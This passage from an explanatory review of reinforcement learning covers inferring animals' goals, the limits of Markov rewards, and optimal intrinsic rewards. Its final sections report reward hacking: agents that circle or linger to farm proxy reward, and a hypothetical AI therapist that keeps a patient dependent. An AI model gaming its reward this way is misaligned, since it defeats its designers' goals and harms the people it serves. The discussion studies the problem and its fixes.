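The best weights are therefore the average differences, rescaled. Suppose a rat's average differences are 0.12 for amount, 0.12 for delay and 0.02 for side. The square root of the sum of their squares is √0.0292, or about 0.171. Dividing each average by this number gives weights of about 0.70, 0.70 and 0.12. The highest possible score is the length of the arrow, which is also about 0.171.

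Amir and colleagues compared the rats with simulated animals that met the same odours but chose wells at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights for amount and delay, but not for side, and they had higher alignment scores. When random weights replaced the best ones, the real rats no longer scored higher. These results are consistent with the rats preferring more sugar sooner, which their free choices had already shown.

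The weights may not measure how much a rat wants each thing. They only rescale what happened, so they also depend on what the task made possible. Suppose each choice counts as one trial and the rat gets every forced trial right. The forced trials then roughly cancel out, leaving the free choices, which are 7 trials in every 20. Two of the four blocks vary the amount and two vary the delay, so a rat would reach 0.12 on both by choosing the better well on about 84% of its free trials. If the experimenter instead ran three delay blocks and one amount block, and the rat chose exactly as well as before, its averages would be 0.06 for amount and 0.18 for delay. With the same side average, its weights would be about 0.31, 0.94 and 0.10. The rat would seem to care three times as much about delay as about amount, even though only the schedule had changed.

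Requiring the weights to have unit length can also make random choices look like strong preferences. If an animal that chose at random happened to have averages of 0.001, −0.002 and 0.003, its weights would be about 0.27, −0.53 and 0.80, and it would appear to prefer long delays and the right-hand well. Only its tiny alignment score, about 0.004, would show otherwise, so the weights are hard to interpret without the score.

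Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to the weight for side. A rat that goes right more often may like the right-hand well, or it may want only sugar and have a habit of turning right. Amir and colleagues put the side preference into the goal, while Song and colleagues put it into the rule by which the rat chooses. Both approaches are sensible, and we can't tell from the rat's behaviour which is correct.

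The larger limit is that the experimenters chose all three features. They picked amount, delay and side because rats doing this task are known to care about early rewards and large rewards, and to favour one side. If a rat liked switching between wells or sniffing a particular odour, the analysis would have no weight for it. The theory is meant to avoid relying on a list of states fixed by the experimenter, but this application still depends on the experimenters' representation of the task, because they fixed the list of things the analysis can treat the rat as wanting.

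The score above leaves out odours, so two records with the same counts and length belong to the same telic state whatever the odours were. But Song and colleagues found that most rats kept what they learned about a well separate for each odour. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since a rat might use odours to reach a goal that has nothing to do with odours. Still, a theory that derives states from goals would ideally reveal the distinction that the rats' learning depended on, and the inferred goal doesn't reveal it.

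Amir and colleagues also plotted one rat's response times. The rat took longer to choose when its record had a higher score, and its response time had no clear relation to how many trials it had done. This shows how researchers might use telic states to study behaviour, but a single rat can't establish that they explain reaction times in general.

### Does the theory predict probability matching?

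Amir and colleagues also use the theory to explain how agents learn, and claim that in a simple case it produces probability matching, the well-known habit of choosing each option about as often as it wins. If the left lever wins 70% of the time and the right lever 30%, people who match press left on about 70% of trials. They win 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while always pressing left would win 70%.

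In the theory, an agent learns by moving its policy closer to a desired telic state. Amir and colleagues measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another. At each step, the agent finds the projection, which is the distribution in the desired telic state closest to the one its current policy produces. It then adjusts its policy towards the projection. If *θ* is the chance of pressing left, the best new *θ* in the derivation is the share of left presses in the projection.

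Take an agent that presses each lever half the time and wants to win on every trial. The only distributions in that telic state are those in which every trial is a win. The closest one to the current policy keeps all the sequences that consist of wins and scales up their probabilities. The share of left presses in it is therefore the chance that a winning press was on the left:

new *θ* = 0.7*θ* / [0.7*θ* + 0.3(1 − *θ*)]

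Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7, which is exactly probability matching.

But the agent still doesn't win on every trial, and the projection depends on the current policy, so the agent has to find it again. With *θ* at 0.7, the same formula gives 0.49 / 0.58, or about 0.84. Each full step multiplies the odds of pressing left by 7/3:

| Full steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
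|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of pressing left | 50% | 70% | 84% | 93% | 97% |

Further steps approach 100%. An agent that took smaller steps would also pass through 70% and keep going. So this agent matches only if it starts out even, takes one full step and then stops.

The result also depends on the goal. In the 2023 paper, the agent wants to maximise its expected wins, while in the later papers it wants a specific number of them. Suppose it wants to win 60 times in 100. From an even start, the first full step takes it only to 54%, and repeated steps bring it towards 75%, the policy that wins 60 times in 100 on average. The process would settle at 70% only if the agent had the strange goal of winning exactly 58 times in 100.

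Under Amir and colleagues' formula, which is correct, the best policy matches the choice frequencies in the projection. They describe this result as "similar" to the probability matching found in people, but the projection's choice frequencies generally differ from the levers' chances of winning. The theory doesn't explain why people would keep matching after long practice unless it also explains why they stop learning after one step.

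### Predictions that still need testing

Several of the theory's other predictions are more distinctive. Amir and colleagues expect an agent with telic states to learn some tasks faster than one that learns its states from rewards. For example, a rat might have to visit several places in order, within time limits, before it gets any food. The rat would know from its goal which visits to remember and for how long, whereas a reward at the end gives little guidance. They also expect such an agent to cope better when the food moves but the goal stays the same. They haven't yet compared the two kinds of agent on either point. The first prediction also assumes that the rat already has a detailed representation of its goal, which may be the hardest part to learn.

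They make two predictions about the brain, which they call speculative. The first is that the brain should represent the motivational side of two experiences differently only if the agent prefers one of them. The second is that the brain should represent two experiences that serve the same goal more similarly at higher levels of processing. They cite a study in which brain regions involved in memory and navigation seemed to organize actions by how similar their outcomes were along dimensions relevant to the goal. That agrees with the second prediction, but the study wasn't designed to distinguish the telic-state account from other theories.

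The theory also allows an agent to change its goal when the original is too hard. In one simulation, an agent moves along a line for 30 steps, and its goal is to finish in a region centred on position 2. When the region moves to 2.5, the agent can no longer get there with a small enough change to its usual behaviour, so the algorithm adds an intermediate goal. A chess player does something similar by trying to control the centre in the opening instead of planning a checkmate. If animals do this too, an observer could easily mistake an animal's intermediate goal for its final one.

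A direct test of the central claim would keep the task the same and change only what the animal wants. An experimenter could use four odours, two leading to different foods and two to different amounts of water, and record the same rats when hungry and when thirsty. If goals determine states, a hungry rat should distinguish the food odours and treat the water odours more or less alike, and a thirsty rat should do the reverse. If the rat keeps all four odours apart in both conditions, as Song's rats kept their three apart, its representation would depend on more than its current goal.

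## Can every goal a designer has be written as a reward for the agent?

The methods in the last section infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. A designer starts with a goal and has to find rewards that will lead an agent to pursue it. The reward hypothesis, which most reinforcement learning researchers take for granted, implies that such rewards exist. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the hypothesis in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

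A scalar is a single number. The agent receives one at each step and tries to make the total as high as it can on average. If the hypothesis is right, even a goal with several parts can be expressed this way. For example, a designer of self-driving taxis would have to balance safety, punctuality and energy use in a single number.

### Alice's task and Bob's reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine the hypothesis through two characters, Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who learns from reward. Alice may know every detail of the environment, while Bob has to learn about it by acting and may represent it much more crudely. Abel and colleagues treat reward as the language Alice uses to tell Bob what to do, which lets them ask whether it can express every task.

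"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways for Alice, the designer, to define a task for Bob, the agent. She can divide Bob's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses that task if all the acceptable policies earn the same expected total from the start and every other policy earns less. She can also rank the policies, for instance as great, good and bad, and leave some pairs unranked. Or she can rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This can capture a task such as "get to the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least get halfway in under twenty".

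Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. They prove that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express. Some are unsurprising. For example, if Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches, his total reward can't reflect it. A more interesting case is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but should always keep to the same one. No reward based only on the robot's position and current move can make the four policies "always north", "always south", "always east" and "always west" better than every other policy.

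### A proof with two rooms

A smaller example shows why. A robot starts in room 1 and alternates between rooms 1 and 2, whatever it does. Each room has a left lever and a right lever. Alice wants the robot to press the lever on the same side in both rooms, but doesn't mind which side.

Let *L*₁ and *R*₁ be the rewards for pressing left and right in room 1, and *L*₂ and *R*₂ the rewards in room 2. The middle columns of the table show two attempts to find rewards that work.

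| Policy | Reward per round | Left pays 1 in both rooms, right pays 0 | Same, but right pays 2 in room 1 | 1 for matching the previous press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | *L*₁ + *L*₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always right | *R*₁ + *R*₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Left, then right | *L*₁ + *R*₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, then left | *R*₁ + *L*₂ | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The rewards for "always left" and "always right" add up to *L*₁ + *L*₂ + *R*₁ + *R*₂, and so do the rewards for the two mixed policies. Suppose that "always left" and "always right" both earn the highest possible amount, *M*. The mixed policies then earn 2*M* between them. Neither can earn more than *M*, so each earns exactly *M*. Alice can't make both of her acceptable policies optimal without making the unacceptable ones optimal too. (If later rewards count for less, each room's rewards are multiplied by a fixed factor, and the argument still works.)

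This happens because an agent can choose its optimal actions state by state. If left and right are both optimal in each room, any combination of them is optimal. That remains true when the presses affect which room comes next, as long as both acceptable policies visit both rooms. Abel and colleagues prove the opposite case, in which the robot has to press different sides in the two states.

If the robot's state records the previous press as well as the room, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever a press matches the one before it and 0 otherwise. The last column shows that, after the first press, "always left" and "always right" earn 2 per round and the mixed policies earn 0. A Markov reward can now express Alice's goal, although the rooms, the levers and her wishes are the same. The goals a Markov reward can express therefore depend on what the agent's state records.

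A state can also record too little for a much simpler task. If the rat in the box with the lamps treats all trials as alike, a reward based on its own states and actions could favour the left or right lever, but not whichever lever is under the red lamp.

Alice can check for these obstacles with linear programming. A policy's expected total is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, with later rewards discounted. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality, and linear programming can solve large sets of those quickly. Abel and colleagues show that it is enough to compare each acceptable policy with the unacceptable policies that differ from it in one state. In the two rooms, the algorithm would search for rewards that give "always left" and "always right" the same expected total, as far above the mixed policies' totals as possible.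 The largest possible margin is zero, so no suitable reward exists.

The algorithm needs a description of the environment as input, which matters because one reward may fail to express a task in two environments even when each has a suitable reward. Abel and colleagues also ran the algorithm on random tasks in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real designers don't pick their tasks at random, so we can't infer from these results how often the problem comes up in practice.

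Even when a suitable reward exists, it may not be the obvious one. In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with a goal and a fire, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to policies that were close, but not acceptable.

### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. Like Amir and colleagues, they treat a goal as a set of preferences over experience, which here means preferences between probability distributions over histories of observations and actions. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences meet five conditions, four of which come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern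 published in the 1940s.

*Completeness* means that for any two options, the designer either prefers one or finds them equally good. A designer who cannot compare a more just outcome with a more merciful one violates this condition, because being unable to compare them is different from finding them equally good.

*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Preferences that ignore small differences can violate it, as when the walker treats similar chances of getting coffee as equal.

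*Independence* means that mixing each of two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a toss between a banana and chocolate. Goals with a limit can break this condition. Suppose a courier robot should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its risk of a crash at or below 10%. The fast route brings 10 deliveries with a 20% risk, and the slow route brings 6 with no risk, so the slow route is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot goes out. The fast route then brings 5 deliveries on average with a 10% risk, which is within the limit, so it is now better than the slow route, which brings only 3.

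*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A designer who puts safety before everything else violates this condition. If A is a fast delivery, B is a slow delivery and C is an injury, she prefers the slow delivery to any gamble with a chance of injury, however small. With no chance of injury, she prefers the fast delivery, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

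If a goal meets these four conditions, each history has a single value, called its utility. The designer could then reward each step by the change in utility it brings. But calculating that change may require remembering the whole history.

The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes the need for this memory. When the same event comes before two possible futures, the gap in value between them has to shrink by a factor that depends only on the event. This factor, *γ*, lies between 0 and 1. The value of a history then follows a simple rule:

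value of an event and what follows = *r*(event) + *γ*(event) × value of what follows

Alice's task in the two rooms breaks this condition. After a left press in room 1, she prefers a left press in room 2, but after a right press she prefers a right one. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the difference in value between two futures, but it can't reverse which one she prefers.

Few people would want to give up transitivity, but independence and continuity rule out limits and absolute priorities, which engineers often want. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals with limits can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan. If the toss sends the courier robot out, the fast route again carries a 20% risk, so the robot would no longer want to follow the plan it preferred before the toss. They consider this harder to accept than a failure of independence in general. A designer might still accept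 it, for instance if a regulator checks only the average risk.

### When the designer sees more than the agent

So far, the preferences have been about the agent's own observations. Bowling and colleagues also consider what they call objective goals, where the preferences belong to a designer with a separate stream of observations. She may see everything the agent sees, along with its actions and other things it can't observe. Their theorem also applies to her histories. If her preferences meet the five conditions, some reward expresses them, but she has to calculate it from her own observations.

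She then has to pass it to the agent. She could send the reward and the factor *γ* separately, but Bowling and colleagues have her combine them into one number, as in standard reinforcement learning. At step *i* she sends

*γ*₁ × *γ*₂ × … × *γ*ᵢ₋₁ × *r*ᵢ

where each value comes from her observations. The agent's only job is to add these numbers up.

The designer and the agent have to agree on which of them discounts later rewards. Suppose the designer values anything that comes one step later half as much. One job yields 10 immediately, and another yields 24 one step later. She applies the discount herself, so she sends the agent a reward of 10 for the first job and 12 for the second. An agent that adds up its rewards chooses the second job, as she wanted. But many learning programs apply their own discount. If the agent also halves later rewards, it values the second job at 6 and chooses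 the first.

Objective goals also cover the task with the two rooms. Alice can record the previous press herself and give a reward of 1 for each match, even if the robot's state contains only the room. Bowling and colleagues suggest that their result should extend to designers who keep running records like this.

The robot, however, can't detect why the same press in the same room sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't. It can still earn the maximum by always pressing left. But if it presses right once by accident, it loses the reward for that press and for the next one. A robot that remembered its last press would lose only one reward, because it could keep pressing right.

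In other tasks, the agent can't do well. Suppose the designer of the box with the lamps places the red lamp at random and rewards presses under it, but the rat can't see colour. The reward expresses her goal perfectly, yet the rat earns a pellet on only half of the trials, whatever it does. The theorem guarantees that the reward ranks policies as the designer would, but not that the agent can follow the best one.

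*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) considers an agent that bases its choices on a few features of its history, such as the last few observations, so that some histories look the same to it. The agent can act optimally only if, for each group of equally long histories that look the same, one action is optimal after all of them. If the red lamp is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the rat that can't see colour would need to press different levers in situations that look the same to it. If the red lamp is always on the left, only one of these situations can arise, so the rat does just as well without seeing colour.

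If a goal depends on something the agent can't observe, the designer may have to give the agent a way to tell apart the situations that call for different actions, in addition to the reward. In the two rooms, a light above the lever the robot last pressed would be enough. But an agent can receive an observation and leave it out of its state, as a side-follower with good eyesight does. Abel and colleagues leave open the case where Alice doesn't know how Bob represents state.

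A designer can, in effect, always meet the fifth condition by recording enough, so the condition limits what she records more than what goals she can have. Bowling and colleagues handle risk aversion this way. In a version of their example, the agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then picks 0 or 1 itself. The designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always picking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Picking the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. Picking the opposite is therefore better, but the agent can do so reliably only if its state records the first number.

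With that record, a Markov reward can make this policy optimal. But the goal also breaks independence, which Bowling and colleagues don't mention. The designer prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. Mixing each equally with a certain 0 turns the first into an even chance of 0 or 1, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and leaves the second as a certain 0, which scores 0. Her preference reverses, and better records can't fix that. The reward can reproduce her favourite policy in this task, but not her whole ranking.

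### Goals that no reward expresses

An agent can have an optimal policy even when no reward expresses the goal. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this for preferences that are complete, transitive and "consistent". Consistency is a weaker form of independence, in which mixing two options with the same third option can turn a preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

A designer who regards some event as an unacceptable risk may compare safe options in the usual way, but judge any option that carries a chance of the event only by the size of that chance. Adding the same risk to two safe options of different value therefore makes them equally good to her. No reward expresses this goal, yet there is a policy that is optimal after every possible history. The result doesn't cover the courier robot with the 10% limit, because the preference in that case reverses.

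This matters for training language models on people's comparisons between answers. Colaço Carr and colleagues note that earlier guarantees for such methods assume the comparisons reflect some underlying reward, which is hard to verify.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give up only continuity. In the case they study most closely, the agent compares policies first by their probability of staying safe, and by expected reward only if those probabilities are equal. The reward becomes two numbers in strict order of priority. They prove that, as with an ordinary reward, a single policy is best from every starting state and needs no random choices. With goals that set limits, the best policy may have to choose at random and may depend on where the agent starts.

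In practice, designers often use a large penalty instead. Suppose a safe route is worth 10 and a shortcut is worth 100 but has a one-in-a-thousand risk of injury. With a penalty of 100,000 for an injury, the shortcut is worth 100 − 100 = 0, so the agent takes the safe route. But a new shortcut with a one-in-a-million risk is worth 100 − 0.1 = 99.9, so the agent takes it. For any fixed penalty, some risk could be small enough to be worth taking. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, and that strict priorities suit only goals that allow no trade-offs.

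Others object to the reward hypothesis more broadly. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of the dogmas that have shaped the field. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for abandoning the reward function. It claims that maximising reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret, and that nobody knows how to split a problem as large as the video game *Zelda*, where rewards are rare, into smaller reward problems. If these claims are correct, they would be a good reason to specify some goals in another way, but they wouldn't show that a reward can't express them.

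### Reward as a language

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) also treats reward as a kind of language. The rewards and the rule for combining them are its syntax, and the resulting preferences over policies are its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different sets of rewards can mean the same thing, just as two differently worded sentences can. In the mistake with the two jobs, the designer and the agent used the same numbers, 10 and 12, but gave them different meanings by combining them with different rules.

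The distinction also helps with combining goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that sometimes wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece, and at other times wants the big piece and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the big piece and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

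However, Abel and Ho overstate the earlier result about Alice and Bob. They write that any finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses, but the original theorem is only that some environments do. In an environment with a single state, for example, Alice can always express her set by giving a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

Goals can also be written in other languages, including limits, strict priorities and temporal logic, which can describe the order in which things should happen. Many of these can express goals that a Markov reward can't, but some are harder to compute with. For example, average reward per step can express more than discounted reward but is harder to calculate.

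Abel and Ho leave open whether it is better to start from rewards or from preferences. Rewards are convenient because standard algorithms can use them directly. But if Alice had started by choosing a reward for each lever, she might have kept adjusting the numbers without realising that none would work. By writing down the acceptable policies first, she could have found this out before training the robot.

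## Is the designer's own objective the best reward to give a limited agent?

A reward can express a designer's goal perfectly and still be hard to learn from. A chess program that earns 1 for a win and nothing for anything else gets no guidance during the game. Its designer may add a reward for something easier to achieve, such as capturing a piece, and hope that this helps the program learn to win.

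In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) distinguish the objective the designer uses to judge the agent from the reward the agent learns from, which engineers usually treat as the same thing. They argue that because real agents have limits, designers should often give them a reward that differs from the objective.

### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward as follows:

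best *r* = arg max over *r* in *R* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], where *m* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *m*⟩

*A* is the agent, including its memory and its way of learning, and *A*(*r*) is the agent when it learns from the reward *r*. *R* is the set of rewards the designer considers. *P* gives the probability of each environment *m* the agent might be placed in. The history *h* is everything the agent observes and does in its lifetime there. The fitness function *F* gives each history a score, and 𝔼 is the average over environments and the chance events within them.

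To test a reward *r*, the designer samples an environment, lets the agent act and learn in it, and gives the resulting history a fitness score. She repeats this many times, averages the scores, and does the same for the next reward. The agent never receives the fitness score and only tries to collect as much *r* as it can.

*R* must include a reward that follows fitness, such as 1 for each child if fitness is the number of children. The best reward in *R* therefore scores at least as high as this one and may score higher.

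### Two boxes of food

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent in a grid of 36 squares, which barriers with gaps divided into four areas. Two of the four corners held a box each. The boxes' locations varied between the agent's lifetimes but stayed the same within each one.

The agent could move in four directions, open a box or eat. Each closed box contained food. When the agent opened one, it stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or lose the food. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. The agent always knew where it was, whether it was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate in its lifetime.

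The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation and updates its estimates after every step. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. Each gave a number between −1 and 1 that depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's location.

In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps, but food appeared only in the second half. The table shows the rewards that worked best in the second version.

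| The agent's situation | Best reward overall | Best reward that follows fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

For the first 10,000 steps, the agent is always hungry, so the fitness-based reward is −0.01 whatever the agent does. This gives the agent no reason to learn where the boxes are. Under the best reward, the penalty is smaller on the step after the agent opens a box, so the agent learns to reach and open the boxes before they contain any food. It can then start eating as soon as food appears.

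Agents with the best reward also ate more meals when food was there from the start. In that version, the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close, which took 10 steps on average. Agents with the best reward went back and forth between the boxes, which was usually quicker.

Small details affected learning even among rewards that follow fitness. The best of them gave the agent a slightly negative reward for being hungry. Since the agent's estimates started near zero, every action it had tried soon looked worse than the ones it hadn't, so it explored more. Rewards that gave exactly 0 for hunger did far worse than the best reward, presumably because they didn't encourage this exploration.

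Singh and colleagues see natural selection as a designer of this kind. It favours animals that leave more descendants, but the animals themselves find food and play rewarding. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an animal that understood the world perfectly would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible, while one without this understanding does better if it also values things like eating. On this view, extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ only in degree, because sex and childhood play both merely predict reproductive success, though play predicts it less directly.

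### Why the gain depends on the agent's limits

An agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's objective, because with that objective as its reward it would already behave in the way that scores best. Sorg and colleagues present this as a conjecture, but it follows almost directly from their definition of an unlimited agent, whose designer can choose any rule for turning histories into actions.

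One example is a simulated bird that looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. Each time the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at one of the other two ends. In one experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never needed to look more than 8 steps ahead to find food, so with 8 or more steps of planning, a reward for worms alone was already best. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever the reward. A different reward helped only between these extremes, where it was sometimes worth as much as two extra steps of planning.

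In another experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and it didn't remember which corridors it had checked. With a reward only for worms, it almost never ate. It kept expecting food where it had found food before, but the new worm was always somewhere else. The best reward Sorg and colleagues found was

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*)

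where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action at once earns nothing from the second term, while an action it last took 20 steps ago earns about 0.94. The bird therefore kept moving and found about 75 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 6 for a bird that moved at random.

However, a bird that kept track of where it had looked and was rewarded only for worms found about 115. So the different reward made up for only part of the missing memory, and a designer who can improve the agent's state representation may do better to start there.

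A different reward can also steer an agent away from places it can't predict. In a third world, the bird couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room, so it went in expecting to sometimes come out on the other side, but came out on the side where it had entered. The best reward penalized it for entering places where its predictions were often wrong. With that reward, the bird learned to take the long way round and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, up from 14. This was almost as many as the best possible bird that stays out of the dark room.

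A short lifetime also limits an agent. When food was always in the closed boxes, the Q-learning agent would eventually have learned the best behaviour from a simple reward for eating, but 10,000 steps weren't enough.

A reward that makes up for an agent's limit may become a bad one if the limit disappears. The forgetful bird's reward gives far more weight to variety than to worms. A bird with a good memory could not eat more with this reward than with a reward for worms alone, and would probably eat less.

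Searching for the best reward by trying every one also doesn't scale to large problems, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* points out. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead improve the reward gradually while the agent is learning. Both methods depend on scoring the results correctly, so neither can help a designer whose fitness function measures the wrong thing.

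### An agent that never leaves the corridor

Under some of the 54,000 rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more often than under the best one, but didn't take the time to eat. The reward for opening boxes was meant to lead the agent to eat, but the agent pursued that reward instead of food.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show how little it can take to cause this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Their example has three states, which could be a waiting room, a corridor and a prize room. At each step in the waiting room, a robot can try to leave, and it succeeds with a small probability *ε*. In the corridor, it receives a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or go on to the prize room. The prize room gives a large reward *M* and sends the robot back to the waiting room. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

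The *value* of a state, *V*, is how much more or less than the best average the robot can expect to earn in total from that state onwards, if it acts as well as possible. The corridor has a low reward but a high value, because the prize is next. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward conflates the two if

*c* × proxy + *k* = (1 − *β*) × *r* + *β* × *V*

where *r* is the true reward. The numbers *c*, which is positive, and *k* only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The degree of conflation *β* is above 0 and at most 1, and at 1 the proxy is pure value.

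Suppose *ε* is 1% and the prize is worth 101. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 101 − 1 = 100, or about 0.98 per step. The waiting room has value 0 in the table, since only differences in value matter.

| Reward the robot learns from | Waiting room | Corridor | Prize room | Average from going round | Average from staying in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 101 | 0.98 | −1 |
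| 95% true reward, 5% value | 0 | 3.95 | 100.95 | 1.03 | 3.95 |
| Pure value | 0 | 98.04 | 100.02 | 1.94 | 98.04 |

With 5% conflation, the prize room still has by far the largest reward, but the robot can visit it only about once in 102 steps. It can collect a reward of 3.95 in the corridor at every step, so it stays there, which is the worst thing it could do by the true reward. In this example, any conflation above about 2% is enough to cause this behavior.

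The paper's main theorem is that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the robot will stay in the corridor if the prize is large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting room is low enough. The proof guarantees this when *ε* is below *β*/3 and *M* is above 9/*β*². These bounds are stricter than necessary. At 5% conflation they require a prize above 3,600, although 101 was already enough.

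The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues haven't yet proved a general result. They suggest that other environments are dangerous in the same way when the agent can't often revisit the states with high reward but can often visit other states that have high value and a reward well below average. They also expect that rewards in real systems won't fit their exact definition of conflation.

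### How value gets into the reward

A designer can add value to the reward by hand, as with the bonus for captured pieces, or the value can come from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant assumes that she likes them, it will cook more vegetables instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

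A common way to learn a reward from people is to show them pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The method assumes that they compare only the rewards within each clip, but people also care about where a clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and people judge it partly by where it leads, the method learns pure value with enough data. When *ε* is 1%, the robot would then stay in the corridor for any prize above about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

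Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely, apparently because the learned reward was high when it was close to the key.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats people who wash their hands compulsively. A human therapist may ask a patient to hold back from washing for a minute, then for longer. If the AI were rewarded for each minute of holding back, it might keep asking for one minute, since a cured patient would no longer need to hold back.

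The best-known case of an agent going in circles for reward is a simulated bicycle in Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. Marklund and colleagues write that it circled the goal. But Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a passage from the original paper in which the agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The flaw is the same in both accounts, because the agent was rewarded for half of every circle and not penalised for the other half.

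### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a way to give guidance without this flaw. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, that says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives a bonus of

*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

in addition to its usual reward, where *γ* is the discount factor. The agent gains the bonus when it makes progress and pays it back when it retreats.

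Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a short road that has four places in a row and the goal just past the fourth. Each step between places gives a reward of −1, the last step into the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. The potentials of the four places are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9.

| Total reward | No bonus | 3 extra for each step forward | Bonus from potentials |
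|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |

With the plain bonus, every detour adds 1 to the agent's total reward, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. With potentials, a detour reduces the total by 2, as it did with no bonus. The potentials along any route cancel out except for the first and last, so every route to the goal earns 9 extra and the ranking of the routes stays the same.

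This also works with discounting. If *γ* is 0.9, the step from potential 0 to potential 3 gives a bonus of 2.7. The step back gives a penalty of 3, but it comes one step later, so it is discounted to 2.7.

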